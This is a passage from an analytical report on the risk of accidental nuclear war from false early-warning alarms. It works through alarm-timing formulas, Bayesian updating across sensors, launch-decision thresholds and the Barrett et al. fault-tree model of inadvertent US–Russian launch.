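In a 30-day crisis, about the length of the American alert in 1962, the expected number of alarms is 143 × 30/365, or 11.75, where 143 is the average yearly number of conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983. If the decision time is 16 minutes, the best guess for Russia when it faces land-based missiles and plans to launch on warning, the share of alarms left unresolved is exp(−16/3.5), or 1.0 percent. The expected number of unresolved alarms is then 0.12, and the probability of at least one is about 11 percent. If the decision time is 5 minutes, the unresolved share is 24 percent and the probability rises to about 94 percent.

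| Decision time (minutes) | Share of alarms unresolved | Expected number in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 40% | 4.6 | 99% |
| 5 | 24% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.68 | 49% |
| 16 | 1.0% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 20.25 | 0.3% | 0.036 | 3.5% |

These figures are for one country. If both countries had a decision time of 16 minutes and the same alarm rate, the chance that at least one would face an unresolved alarm would be about 22 percent.

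The result is also very sensitive to the mean resolution time, y, because y is inside the exponential. With a decision time of 16 minutes, the probability over the 30 days is 56 percent if y is 6 minutes, but about one in a million if y is 1 minute. Barrett and colleagues thought any value from 1 to 6 minutes was possible.

### How Wallace and colleagues reached 50 percent

Wallace and colleagues concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50 percent of lengthy crises. They wrote while both sides were deploying missiles with short flight times. In 1983 Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, claimed that the new American missiles in Europe would leave only five to seven minutes to avert a war.

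They thought such missiles would force both superpowers into launch on warning in a serious crisis, and found evidence that both governments thought so too. Waiting to launch under attack could leave no time to decide. If submarine missiles appear to be approaching the United States, the table of decision times gives a best guess of 3.25 minutes under launch on warning and none under launch under attack. They assumed launch on warning and used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate how often one would be severe enough to trigger an attack.

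With the formula above, a 30-day crisis and 143 alarms a year, the probability is 50 percent when the decision time is about ten minutes. None of the best guesses for decision time under launch on warning is near ten minutes, but a mixture of alarms with longer and shorter decision times can also give 50 percent. Suppose the United States has 20.25 minutes when an alarm resembles a land-based attack and 3.25 minutes when it resembles a submarine attack. The probability is then 3.5 percent if no alarms are of the submarine kind, 50 percent if one in seven is, and about 90 percent if half are.

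The estimate therefore depends heavily on an unknown fraction, for which Barrett and colleagues treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Launch on warning gives leaders more time, which by the formula alone should reduce the risk, but it also lets many more alarms count as evidence of an attack. For an apparent land-based attack on the United States, it raises the best-guess decision time from 15.25 to 20.25 minutes, which cuts the share of alarms left unresolved from 1.3 to 0.3 percent. But if only alarms that reach a Threat Assessment Conference count under launch under attack, while every conference on a possible threat counts under launch on warning, the alarm rate would rise from 0.86 to 143 a year. Unresolved alarms would then go from about one in 90 years to about one every two years. This comparison is rough, and it probably understates the added risk of launch on warning,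 because none of the six Threat Assessment Conferences is known to have involved two families of sensors making the same mistake.

### Marsh's case for launch under attack

Marsh considered the American system in peacetime and assumed a policy of launch under attack. She concluded, much more reassuringly, that the United States would probably never launch by mistake if it kept this policy and the alarm rate stayed the same.

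Her expected wait of at least 19,467 years depends on how closely two false alarms, one on each family of sensors, must coincide. They must indicate roughly the same launch and impact locations, and they must overlap for at least the three minutes needed to carry out a launch order. A false alarm that looks like a 30-minute attack can last at most 30 minutes, because by then the absence of explosions would show that it was false. The second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first.

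For a submarine attack with a 12-minute flight, the second alarm must follow within nine minutes, and the expected wait for such a pair is about 58,400 years. Both figures are based on a combined rate of one false alarm a year for the two families. Marsh considered them minimum waits because they include pairs of alarms on the same family of sensors and ignore the requirement that the two agree.

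The rate of one alarm a year matters more here than elsewhere because an overlap needs two alarms, so the frequency of overlaps depends on the square of the alarm rate. If Marsh had used the 143 conferences on possible threats, her method would have given about one qualifying pair a year instead of one every 19,467 years.

That would be too pessimistic, because most of those alarms end long before minute 27. With a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes, the chance that a new alarm begins while another is still open is 143 × 3.5/525,600, or about 0.00095. The chance that both then stay open for three more minutes is exp(−3/3.5) squared, or 0.18. Multiplying 143 by these two probabilities gives one such overlap about every 41 years. An overlap that could cause a mistaken launch would be rarer, since the alarms must come from different families and indicate the same attack. Even so, this starting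 estimate is much shorter than 19,467 years, mainly because of the choice of which events to count.

Marsh's result also requires the state to have a second family of sensors and to wait for its readings. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's system for launching on early warning probably lacks this safeguard.

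Marsh disagrees with Wallace and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about which policy a government would follow in a severe crisis. Like them, Marsh thought launch on warning was dangerous, and wrote that it could put the president in the "hot" seat nearly once a year.

### When alarms overlap

Sennott returned to the subject in "Overlapping False Alarms", a chapter of *Breakthrough* (1987), a book by American and Soviet authors. Overlapping alarms are a problem for the basic formula because it treats each one separately, as if the staff had nothing else to deal with and the leadership had no other reason to worry.

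One danger is that two alarms could seem to confirm each other. Under a launch-under-attack policy, two unrelated faults could satisfy the requirement for two kinds of evidence. Even under a launch-on-warning policy, a second alarm could make a doubtful first one seem more credible.

When alarms overlap, the staff may also take longer to resolve each one because, as Marsh noted, multiple errors may confuse people. She thought the complexity of the warning system might magnify mistakes when forces were on alert. Longer resolution times mean a larger y in the formula. If confusion raised the mean resolution time from 3.5 to 6 minutes, the share of alarms outlasting a 16-minute decision time would rise from 1 percent to 7 percent.

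Alarms can also overlap, creating one long period of uncertainty. If an alarm arrived every 3.5 minutes on average and each took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the typical unbroken stretch with at least one unresolved alarm would last six minutes, even though no alarm had become harder to resolve.

Independent alarms would almost never overlap at ordinary rates. With 143 alarms a year, the chance of any overlap in a 30-day crisis is about 1 percent. Overlapping alarms are more likely to have a common cause, as on 3 June 1980. Marsh pointed out that a single real launch can also look like two if a satellite and a radar place it in different locations.

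A second alarm can also be reassuring. Marsh argued that if staff have already dismissed one alarm, another supports the conclusion that something in the system has failed. The shifting displays of June 1980 had this effect because they did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce. It is hard to predict whether a particular overlap of alarms would reassure staff or worry them more.

### A few slow alarms

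The exponential assumption implies that an alarm still open after ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new alarm. This seems unlikely, because a telephone call to the sensor site settles the easy cases quickly and the alarms that remain open tend to be the difficult ones.

The two alarms of June 1980 show how much durations can vary. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper written soon afterwards, gives times for both. On 3 June, about half an hour passed between the first false display and the end of the Threat Assessment Conference. On 6 June, the staff closed their conference about four minutes after missiles appeared on SAC's screens, although stray indications continued.

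If alarms last 3.5 minutes on average, the exponential formula gives a probability of about one in 5,300 that an alarm lasts at least half an hour. We would then expect 0.2 such alarms among the 999 conferences on possible threats, but there was at least one. This is a reason to suspect that long alarms are more common than the formula predicts, though a single case does not disprove it.

The half-hour duration of the 3 June alarm is also debatable. NORAD's sensors showed nothing from the beginning, and its staff could tell SAC so within minutes. Measuring to that point gives a shorter resolution time than measuring to the end of the conference. For the model, the alarm should count as resolved once nobody with authority to launch would still act on it, but official logs do not record that moment. Soviet alarms are even harder to judge because, according to Podvig (2025), documentary evidence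 about accidents there is virtually nonexistent.

A few alarms that are slow to resolve can raise the chance of running out of time, even if the average resolution time stays the same. Suppose that 95 of every 100 alarms take an average of 2.5 minutes to resolve and the other five take an average of 22.5. The overall mean is still 3.5 minutes, but 2.6 percent of alarms take longer than a 16-minute decision time, compared with 1.0 percent before. The slow group accounts for 94 percent of those. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm in the 30-day crisis rises from 11 to 26 percent.

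With a 5-minute decision time, the same change lowers the chance from 94 to 86 percent, because most alarms now end sooner. An analyst therefore needs to know how long a typical alarm takes when studying short warnings, and how long the few longest alarms take when studying long warnings. The published averages are little help in estimating the longest durations. Using the average for all conferences is especially risky, because the alarms that frighten senior officers are probably among the hardest to explain. Two of the Threat Assessment Conferences lasted five and seven minutes, and each began only after the staff had considered the alarm at a lower level.

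### From an unresolved alarm to a launch

Sennott and Crissey treated retaliation as automatic. Bernard Bereanu went further in a model of nuclear war published in the early 1980s, in which a false alarm in the American warning system automatically triggers the American launch system. The launch sets off the Soviet warning system, which then triggers the Soviet launch system.

Marsh objected that neither model described the American system. The warning computers only reported and evaluated data, a separate computer system controlled the launch procedure, and people checked the information at every step. She also thought that after decades without an attack, a president might be unwilling to launch immediately even if the warning was real.

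A leader would have other choices. Strategic Air Command could order its bombers into the air to protect them, and the bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled later. The leader could also wait and rely on the forces that would survive an attack.

Wallace and colleagues' 50 percent estimate is the chance of a serious unresolved alarm during a crisis, not the chance of war. Barrett and colleagues point out that it does not account for how likely a crisis is. Calculating the annual risk of war also requires the frequency of crises and the launch probability (q). Suppose such a crisis happens once in 50 years. The annual risk is about 0.6 percent if leaders launch in half of all cases where an alarm stays unresolved, and about 0.014 percent, roughly 40 times lower, if they launch in one case in a hundred.

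The formula may understate the danger because it assumes that leaders wait until the last moment. Barrett and colleagues explicitly assume this for unresolved Missile Display Conferences in a crisis, but a frightened leader might act sooner. If he has 16 minutes but acts after five, 24 percent of alarms are still unresolved, compared with 1 percent if he waits the full 16.

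## Updating the probability of attack from imperfect sensors

The timing formula treats an alarm as either open or resolved. While an alarm is open, officers have some degree of belief that the attack is real, and each new sensor report should raise or lower it. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) analyzed this updating with Bayes' rule in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*. They define probability as a degree of belief, which suits this problem because there are no past missile attacks from which to estimate a frequency.

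### One alarm in calm and in crisis

The simplest case needs three numbers. Let α be the expected number of attacks per year, d the probability that the sensor detects a real attack, and λ, as before, the false-alarm rate. True alarms arrive at a rate of αd a year and false ones at a rate of λ, so for any one alarm

odds of attack = αd / λ

The probability of attack is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The inputs below are illustrative, although the false-alarm rate of one a year is close to the 0.86 Threat Assessment Conferences a year in the official series.

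Suppose the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year. In calm times, with an expected attack rate of 0.001 a year, the odds that an alarm is real are 0.99 × 0.001 to 1, or about a 0.1 percent chance of attack. If a crisis raises the attack rate to one a year, the odds become 0.99 to 1, or about a 50 percent chance. Over a 30-day crisis, a rate of one a year means only about an 8 percent chance of attack.

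The same display is therefore about 500 times more likely to mean an attack in the crisis than in calm. Warning teams, however, report a level of confidence rather than a probability. In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), a satellite detects a Russian missile's hot exhaust about a minute after launch, and the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence by minute four. If they grade only the sensor evidence, they will give the same grade in both cases.

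The formula uses only the fact that an alarm occurred, but what the alarm shows matters too. On 3 June 1980, the displays changed without any sensible pattern. Suppose half of all false alarms look like that but only one real attack in a hundred does. Seeing such a display then divides the odds of an attack by 50, so the 50 percent chance in a crisis falls to about 2 percent. The same check would not have helped with the November 1979 alarm, because it came from simulated attack data, which is designed to look like a real attack.

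### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor's reading multiplies the odds of attack by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reading if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none. If the second sensor confirms 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01, or 99. Multiplying the earlier odds by 99 gives about a 9 percent chance of attack in calm and 99 percent in a crisis.

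Even when two good sensors agree, an alarm in calm times is probably false. In this example, both sensors give a false alarm together once a century, but real attacks are so rare that this is still about ten times as common as a detected attack.

A second sensor's failure to detect an attack is also evidence. If the sensor would have confirmed 99 percent of attacks, the lack of a detection divides the odds of attack by 99, and the chance of attack in the crisis drops from 50 percent to 1 percent. Something similar happened in 1995, when Russian radar detected the Norwegian rocket. According to *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), data from Russia's satellites reassured its leaders that the United States had not launched its land-based Minuteman or MX missiles. The satellites monitored the American missile fields, so the absence of a detection was strong evidence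 against a large attack from there but much weaker evidence against a single missile launch from a submarine.

Silence can also be evidence of a coming attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a Bayesian model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted at the time. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely the silence is if an attack is coming than if it isn't.

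How much the absence of a warning should lower the probability of attack depends on the sensor's coverage. By 2000, Forden and colleagues wrote, most of the Russian satellites had failed, and a failed satellite reports no attack whether or not there is one. The American system can have gaps too. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzes rates a sensor system green, the top rating, if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come. If a radar system covers exactly 75 percent and detects 99 percent of the missiles there, it will miss about 26 percent of attacks. If it detects nothing, the probability of attack in a crisis falls from 50 percent to about 20 percent, compared with 1 percent at full coverage. Even the 20 percent figure assumes that an attack is equally likely to come from any part of the area, though an attacker would presumably prefer the gap.

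### When one fault affects both sensors

These figures hold only if the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated. If 10 percent of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also misleads the second, the second sensor confirms all of those and 1 percent of the rest, or 10.9 percent in total. Its likelihood ratio falls from 99 to about 9. The chance of an attack when both sensors report one then falls from 9 percent to about 0.9 percent in calm and from 99 percent to 90 percent in a crisis.

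| Evidence | Calm (0.001 attacks a year) | Crisis (1 attack a year) |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor only | 0.1% | 50% |
| Both sensors agree, independent errors | 9% | 99% |
| Both sensors agree, 10% of false alarms shared | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second sensor silent, independent errors | 0.001% | 1% |
| Second sensor silent, 10% of false alarms shared | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The shared fault makes an alarm from both sensors much weaker evidence of attack. It hardly affects the case where only the first sensor raises an alarm, because a fault that misleads both has evidently not occurred. Checking a second sensor is therefore a reliable way to dismiss a false alarm, even if it is a poor way to confirm an attack.

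Better or additional sensors don't solve the problem if the same fault can mislead them all. If the second sensor never made an independent error, the probability of attack in a calm period would rise only from 0.89 to 0.97 percent. Adding a third sensor as good as the second, but vulnerable to the same fault, would raise it to only 0.96 percent. Three independent sensors would raise it to 91 percent.

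*Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes 2018) summarizes a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, that sensors are very unlikely to give false readings on the same day unless they share a way of failing. Carter worried more about a mix of true and false data. Sensors were not precise enough, or calibrated closely enough against one another, to agree in most cases, so NORAD's commander expected conflicting readings. Adding too many sensors could make both kinds of error more likely by introducing more contradictions, more complicated data processing and new shared faults.

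Contradictory readings become more likely as sensors are added. If each sensor has a 5 percent chance of giving a wrong or missing reading, the chance of at least one such reading is about 10 percent with two sensors and 40 percent with ten. Staff who see disagreement every week may learn to explain it away, which weakens the most useful signal in the table.

Some sources that appear separate also share equipment. According to Hayes, the same infrared satellites and ground facilities supply both the strategic warning system and the one that warns regional commanders about shorter-range missiles, so one bad reading could cause alerts in both. The 2011 instruction calls for two satellites to view an area from different angles, which helps to locate and identify a missile. But both satellites would detect the heat of a jet's afterburner, one of the heat sources Hayes mentions, so their agreement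 is weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

### When the error rates are uncertain

The example treats the error rates as known, but they are estimates, and Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck warn that the evidence behind them may be thin. They ask how an analyst can account for that uncertainty while obeying the laws of probability.

For a single alarm, the analyst can put the average of the plausible false-alarm rates into the formula. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 a year. The average is 1, so the chance of attack in calm is still 0.1 percent. The alarm itself is evidence that the rate is high, because a sensor with the higher rate produces 19 times as many false alarms. Taking a simple average of the chances of attack under each rate, 0.98 percent and 0.05 percent, ignores this evidence and gives 0.52 percent, which is five times too high.

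An analyst can also report a range to show the uncertainty. The statistical interval for Threat Assessment Conferences ran from 0.31 to 1.87 a year. If λ takes those two values, the chance of attack given an alarm is 0.05 to 0.3 percent in calm periods and 35 to 76 percent in a crisis.

Doubt about the second sensor has a larger effect. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that it confirms only 1 percent of false alarms, but sees a 10 percent chance that it is badly designed and would confirm half of them. On average, the analyst then expects it to confirm 5.9 percent of false alarms, nearly six times the most likely figure. If both sensors report an attack in calm times, the chance that the attack is real is 1.6 percent, compared with 9 percent if the analyst had no doubts.

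Experience can reduce this kind of doubt. If the second sensor stayed silent during six false alarms, the chance that it is badly designed would fall from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. None of the six Threat Assessment Conferences is known to have involved the same error in two families of sensors, so the real record is somewhat reassuring. But it can't rule out the shared fault in the earlier example. If one false alarm in ten triggered both sensors, there would be about a 50 percent chance that six false alarms would include no double error. The record also comes from relatively calm years, and crisis conditions could introduce faults that it doesn't reflect.

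Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck also ask how much this uncertainty should affect a decision with such high stakes. Leaders who must decide immediately and care only about the expected outcome need only the average. If they can wait, the uncertainty about a sensor affects how much they can learn from its next reading. A cautious leader might refuse to launch unless the probability of attack was high across the whole plausible range of error rates. A single alarm in the example's crisis would not meet that standard, because the probability of attack could be as low as 35 percent.

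### Strategic intelligence as a vote

NORAD's procedure, as Bruce Blair described it, handled prior beliefs differently. Blair was a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of launch on warning (National Security Archive, 2019). His book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* is based on discussions with American and Russian experts, so his account describes what insiders told him about practice and may not match the written rules.

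Under that procedure, strategic intelligence, meaning broader evidence about whether the adversary was likely to attack, counted as much as satellites or radars, and any two of the three justified high confidence. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior. How much a prior changes the odds should depend on the strength of the intelligence, but NORAD's formula gave intelligence the same fixed weight as a sensor. In the example, an independent second sensor multiplies the odds of attack by 99. Equal weight is therefore justified only if the intelligence shows that an attack has become 99 times more likely, which would raise the attack rate from 0.001 to about 0.1 a year. If tension raises the rate only tenfold, the chance of attack after one sensor alarm is 1 percent, but the formula still allows high confidence.

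With the example's crisis rate of one attack a year, the formula looks more reasonable. One alarm during a crisis then implies a 50 percent chance of attack, compared with 9 percent for alarms from two sensors in calm. The formula rates both as "high confidence", and it gives the same rating to alarms from two sensors in a crisis, when the chance is 99 percent. A president who hears "high confidence" can't tell which of these three situations applies.

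He might also count the intelligence twice. Suppose the intelligence has already led him to believe that the attack rate is one a year. A single alarm should then raise his probability of attack to 50 percent. He next learns that NORAD has high confidence, which is based on the same intelligence. If he assumes instead that two sensors agree, he will multiply the odds by another 99 and reach 99 percent.

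The adversary's behavior can create a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues note that Soviet forces were on alert for virtually the same 30 days as American forces in 1962. When each side's alert is partly a reaction to the other's, an officer who treats the adversary's alert as independent evidence of hostile plans is partly counting his own side's actions. If a false alarm caused the first alert, the officer can mistake the adversary's reaction for evidence that the alarm was real.

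The formula also makes false confirmations more frequent. If a single sensor averages one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is 8 percent. If NORAD required two sensors to agree, the chance would be less than 0.1 percent if their false alarms were independent, or 0.9 percent if 10 percent of false alarms misled both.

In a nuclear crisis, NORAD would have treated unexplained sensor outages as possible sabotage, but they are even weaker evidence of attack. Suppose such outages happen 12 times a year for ordinary reasons, and that sabotage would precede half of all attacks. At the crisis attack rate, the chance of attack is 4 percent after an outage, compared with 50 percent after a satellite alarm. Yet in Blair's account both counted as a positive indication. Taken literally, the rules allowed high confidence when tension was high and a radar had stopped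 working, even if no sensor had detected a missile. Operators also couldn't use the broken radar to check a later false alarm from a satellite.

Russian practice seems to have had some parallels. Barrett and colleagues quote a study edited by Pavel Podvig, which reports that an attack on key parts of the warning system could count as the start of a first strike. In a crisis, the satellite signal might matter less than usual, and the system could send a "missile attack" signal based only on radar. It would then use somewhat stricter criteria to identify a target and track it for longer. These changes are sensible if the system relies on radar alone, but they leave less time to decide how to respond.

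### Choosing a launch threshold

A leader who is prepared to launch before impact needs some idea of how likely an attack must be to justify launching. Marsh set out the choice in a table with four outcomes, based on whether the state is under attack and whether it launches. The two errors are failing to launch during a real attack and launching when there is none. She argued that lowering the chance of one error raises the chance of the other.

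Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, express the choice as a likelihood ratio test. Let C_M be the cost of failing to act when the attack is real, C_F the cost of acting when there is no attack, and P the prior probability of attack. The state minimizes its expected cost by acting if

likelihood ratio > C_F(1 − P) / (C_M P)

Moving the prior to the left side simplifies the rule to acting if the odds of attack exceed C_F/C_M. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is a 50 percent chance of attack. If a mistaken launch is 19 times as harmful as a missed attack, the threshold is 95 percent, and at 999 times it is 99.9 percent.

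Suppose the threshold for launch is a 95 percent probability of attack. In the example's crisis, agreement between two independent sensors gives a probability of 99 percent, which is enough to launch. If a shared fault means that 10 percent of false alarms affect both sensors, agreement gives only 90 percent, which isn't enough. With a threshold of 99.9 percent, even agreement between two independent sensors would not be enough.

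C_M is easy to exaggerate because it includes only the additional harm caused by waiting, not the harm the attack would cause either way. According to Hayes's summary, Carter concluded that enough American forces and command posts would survive a Soviet attack to guarantee massive retaliation, even if delayed. For a state in that position, waiting gives up some military options, whereas a mistaken launch would start an unnecessary nuclear war.

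For a given set of sensors, the choice of rule determines how often each error occurs. The table uses the earlier error rates and assumes that the second sensor also has one false alarm a year and that the sensors miss attacks independently.

| Rule for acting | Real attacks missed | False triggers a year, independent errors | False triggers a year, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 0.01% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
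| First sensor only | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Both sensors | 2% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Requiring both sensors to report an attack doubles the share of attacks missed but cuts false triggers by a factor of 100, or by a factor of about nine if the sensors share faults. Attacks are so rare in calm times that the requirement adds one missed attack per 100,000 years. At the crisis rate, it adds one missed attack per century of crisis and prevents nearly one false trigger a year. Marsh's trade-off between missed attacks and false triggers applies when the sensors stay the same. Carter thought that sensors with fewer outages and a better ability to tell what kind of attack was under way could reduce both errors.

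The table leaves out the time that a second confirmation takes. Blum and Paté-Cornell include time in their model by letting an analyst either issue an alert now or wait for another signal. Waiting is worthwhile if the next signal could change the decision and would arrive in time for leaders to respond.

In the example's crisis, the probability of attack after a single satellite alarm is 50 percent. An independent radar reading would raise it to 99 percent or lower it to 1 percent. If the suspected missile is land-based, the reading is usually worth waiting a few minutes for. The reading may come too late for a missile from a nearby submarine, which leaves a choice between launching on a 50 percent probability and relying on the forces that survive.

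### Where an automatic rule gets its prior

Baum and colleagues treat the threshold for using nuclear weapons as varying with a country's leaders and available weapons. Nobody has to write that threshold down when a person decides, but a rule that acts automatically on a signal needs a fixed condition. Whoever writes that condition is also choosing a prior, even if the rule contains no explicit probabilities.

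If a rule triggers a launch when two sensors agree, its designers may want at least a 95 percent chance that the attack is real. With the example's error rates and independent sensors, the rule meets that standard only if they expect at least 0.19 attacks a year, or about one every five years. If 10 percent of false alarms affect both sensors, they would have to expect about two attacks a year. If the rule triggers on the first sensor alone, they would have to expect one every 19 days. Designers who expect attacks less often than their rule requires are accepting less than a 95 percent chance that the attack is real.

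The historical record doesn't determine the prior probability of attack, because more than sixty years without a nuclear missile attack are statistically compatible with any constant rate from zero to nearly 0.05 a year. If two independent sensors both indicate an attack, the probability that it is real could be anywhere from almost zero to about 80 percent, depending on which rate in that range is used.

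Standley and colleagues tried to derive a prior probability of attack from a database of wars since 1816. There was about one war between states every two years, 62 percent of the participating states were on the defensive, and 46 percent of the wars involved countries that now belong to NATO. They concluded that NATO has about an 8.8 percent chance of being attacked in a given year. They call this treatment simplistic and use it for illustration. It also counts conventional wars, which are much more common than nuclear ones. In the earlier example, an attack rate of 0.088 a year would raise the probability that a single alarm during a calm period signals a real attack from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent.

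Their equations also show that, without any sensor data, acting has the lower expected cost whenever C_M × P is greater than C_F × (1 − P). If the designers weighted both errors equally and set the prior above 50 percent, the rule would call for action before any alarm. Standley and colleagues consider a decision without sensor data unrealistic, since most states have ways of detecting attacks, but an automatic system would follow whatever inputs it was given.

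A prior that is reasonable one month may be wrong the next. With a prior chosen for calm times, the rule may require too much evidence during a real crisis, and if designers leave a crisis prior in place, the rule will treat ordinary false alarms as probable attacks. Software could update the prior from intelligence reports, but it would need error rates for those reports and a way to recognize when several came from the same source.

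Blum and Paté-Cornell's model includes each of these inputs. It represents the credibility of sources explicitly, so one unreliable source can affect the weight of several signals. An analyst supplies the initial probabilities, while the severity assigned to errors reflects the preferences of the leader who will receive the warning. The model treats the adversary's intentions and capabilities as fixed while it runs. If either changes, perhaps because the adversary has a new leader, someone has to notice and restart the model with new inputs.

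## Assembling the fault tree

The most detailed public model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is a fault tree that Barrett and colleagues published in 2013. It combines the alarm counts from 1977–1983, the timing formula, the estimator for failures that have never happened, and an estimate of how often crises occur.

### The gates

The event at the top of the tree is a launch by American or Russian leaders who mistakenly believe that the other country has attacked. An OR gate beneath it joins two branches, one for periods of low tension and one for crises.

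The low-tension branch has an AND gate with four conditions. There is no crisis, a false alarm reaches the level of a Threat Assessment Conference or its Russian equivalent, the staff promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and the leaders decide to launch. The crisis branch has the same steps, but more kinds of alarm can enter it. Three kinds of event can start the sequence:

- An ordinary fault or misreading causes a Threat Assessment Conference.
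- During a crisis, a lower-level alarm is still unresolved when decision time runs out. In calm periods such an alarm would go no further than a Missile Display Conference.
- Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon or launch a stolen missile, and the victim takes it for an attack by the other country.

Barrett and colleagues justify the second kind partly by analogy with the sensor outages that worried NORAD, because Missile Display Conferences are similar to those outages in frequency and duration.

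Analysts disagree about whether the low-tension branch belongs in the tree. Many considered only crises, in effect assuming that no leader would believe a warning that came outside one. Barrett and colleagues therefore ran two versions. Their base case, "Danger Calm", allows a mistaken launch at any time, while "Safe Calm" allows one only during a crisis.

### How rates pass through the gates

The calculation uses annual event rates and converts them to probabilities only at the end. If two independent kinds of alarm arrive at rates x₁ and x₂, the chance of an alarm of either kind in a very short interval dt is (x₁ + x₂)dt, because the chance of both is negligible. The rates therefore add at an OR gate. Statisticians call this merging.

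If two kinds of alarm each arrive once a year on average, their combined rate is two a year, and the probability of at least one alarm within the year is 1 − exp(−2), or 86 percent. Each kind has a 63 percent chance of occurring within the year, so adding the probabilities instead of the rates would give an impossible 126 percent.

At an AND gate, only some alarms pass. If each has an independent probability p of passing, the chance of an alarm that passes during dt is x × dt × p, so alarms leave the gate at a rate of xp. This is called thinning. When several kinds of alarm each face their own gates, the total rate is

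x = Σ xᵢ × (pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

Without the terrorism events, the whole tree reduces to

annual rate = (1 − c) × T × m₀ × q₀ + c × (T + D × u) × m₁ × q₁

Here c is the fraction of time spent in crisis, T is the yearly rate of false alarms that reach a Threat Assessment Conference, and D is the yearly rate of Missile Display Conferences. Both rates cover the two countries together. The unresolved share, u, comes from the timing formula, exp(−w/y). The probability of promotion to a Missile Attack Conference is m, and the launch probability is q. The subscript 0 means calm and 1 means crisis.

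### The inputs

Barrett and colleagues gave most inputs a range, because the evidence did not support single values.

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis | Triangular (0, 0.02, 0.06) a year | One to three crises in 50 years, or none in future |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days, all equally likely | The 1962 crisis, measured by political tension or by military alert |
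| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0 a year (chance 4/7) or 2 a year (chance 3/7), per country | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Missile Display Conferences | One of the seven yearly counts, 43 to 255, per country | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Decision time | Triangular, from (0, 0, 1) to (15, 20.25, 25.5) minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
| Mean resolution time | Triangular (1, 3.5, 6) minutes | Wallace and colleagues; Sennott |
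| Share of alarms that resemble land-based missiles | 0 to 1, all equally likely | No data |
| Promotion to a Missile Attack Conference | Zero-failure estimator | Number of Threat Assessment Conferences so far |
| Launch probability in calm | 2(1−p), mean one-third | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Launch probability in a crisis | 0 to 1, all equally likely, mean one-half | No cases |

A triangular distribution has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and its density follows straight lines between them. Its mean is the average of the three values. For the yearly chance of a crisis, the mean is 0.027, a third higher than the most likely value of 0.02, because the highest value is farther from the most likely value than the lowest is.

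The crisis figures come from the engineer Martin Hellman. The most likely value is based on one superpower crisis in 50 years, the Cuban missile crisis, and the upper limit is based on three possible events. Barrett and colleagues left out the brief American alert during the 1973 Yom Kippur War because it arguably didn't carry the same risk. They also treat crises as originating outside the model, so nothing leaders do during a false alarm can start one.

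The simulation treats each yearly count of Threat Assessment Conferences as a possible yearly rate, so the rate of serious false alarms is exactly zero in more than half of the draws. This keeps the average right but widens the spread of the results.

### A calculation by hand

Before any simulation, average values show how much each branch contributes. A crisis has a 0.027 chance of starting each year and lasts 21.5 days on average, so c, the fraction of time spent in crisis, is about 0.0016, or 14 hours a year.

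In calm periods, the two countries together have 1.71 serious false alarms a year. Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems had worked roughly the same way since 1975, which implies about 63 such alarms over 37 years. None was promoted, so the estimator gives a promotion probability of 1 in 65. Leaders launch in one-third of promoted cases, so the calm branch contributes 1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.009 a year.

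In a crisis, most of the alarms come from the lower level. There are 285 Missile Display Conferences a year in the two countries, of which about 0.45 fall in a crisis. With a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes and the best-guess decision times for launch on warning, the unresolved shares are:

| Country receiving the warning | Apparent land-based missiles | Apparent submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|
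| United States | 0.3% | 40% |
| Russia | 1% | 100% |

The average is 35 percent, which gives 0.16 unresolved crisis alarms a year. Ordinary Threat Assessment Conferences add only 0.003. If one in eight of these alarms leads to a Missile Attack Conference, and leaders launch in half of those cases, the crisis branch contributes 0.01 a year. The one-in-eight figure is back-calculated from the mean that Barrett and colleagues report.

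Unresolved low-level alarms outnumber the other crisis alarms by almost 60 to 1. Excluding them would lower the crisis branch from 0.01 to about 0.0002 a year. Nearly all of the crisis half of the estimate therefore depends on which alarms should count, a point on which Marsh disagrees with Sennott and Crissey. About 99 percent of the unresolved alarms are submarine-missile alarms, and 72 percent of them are in Russia, where the best-guess decision time against submarine missiles is zero.

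### Terrorism

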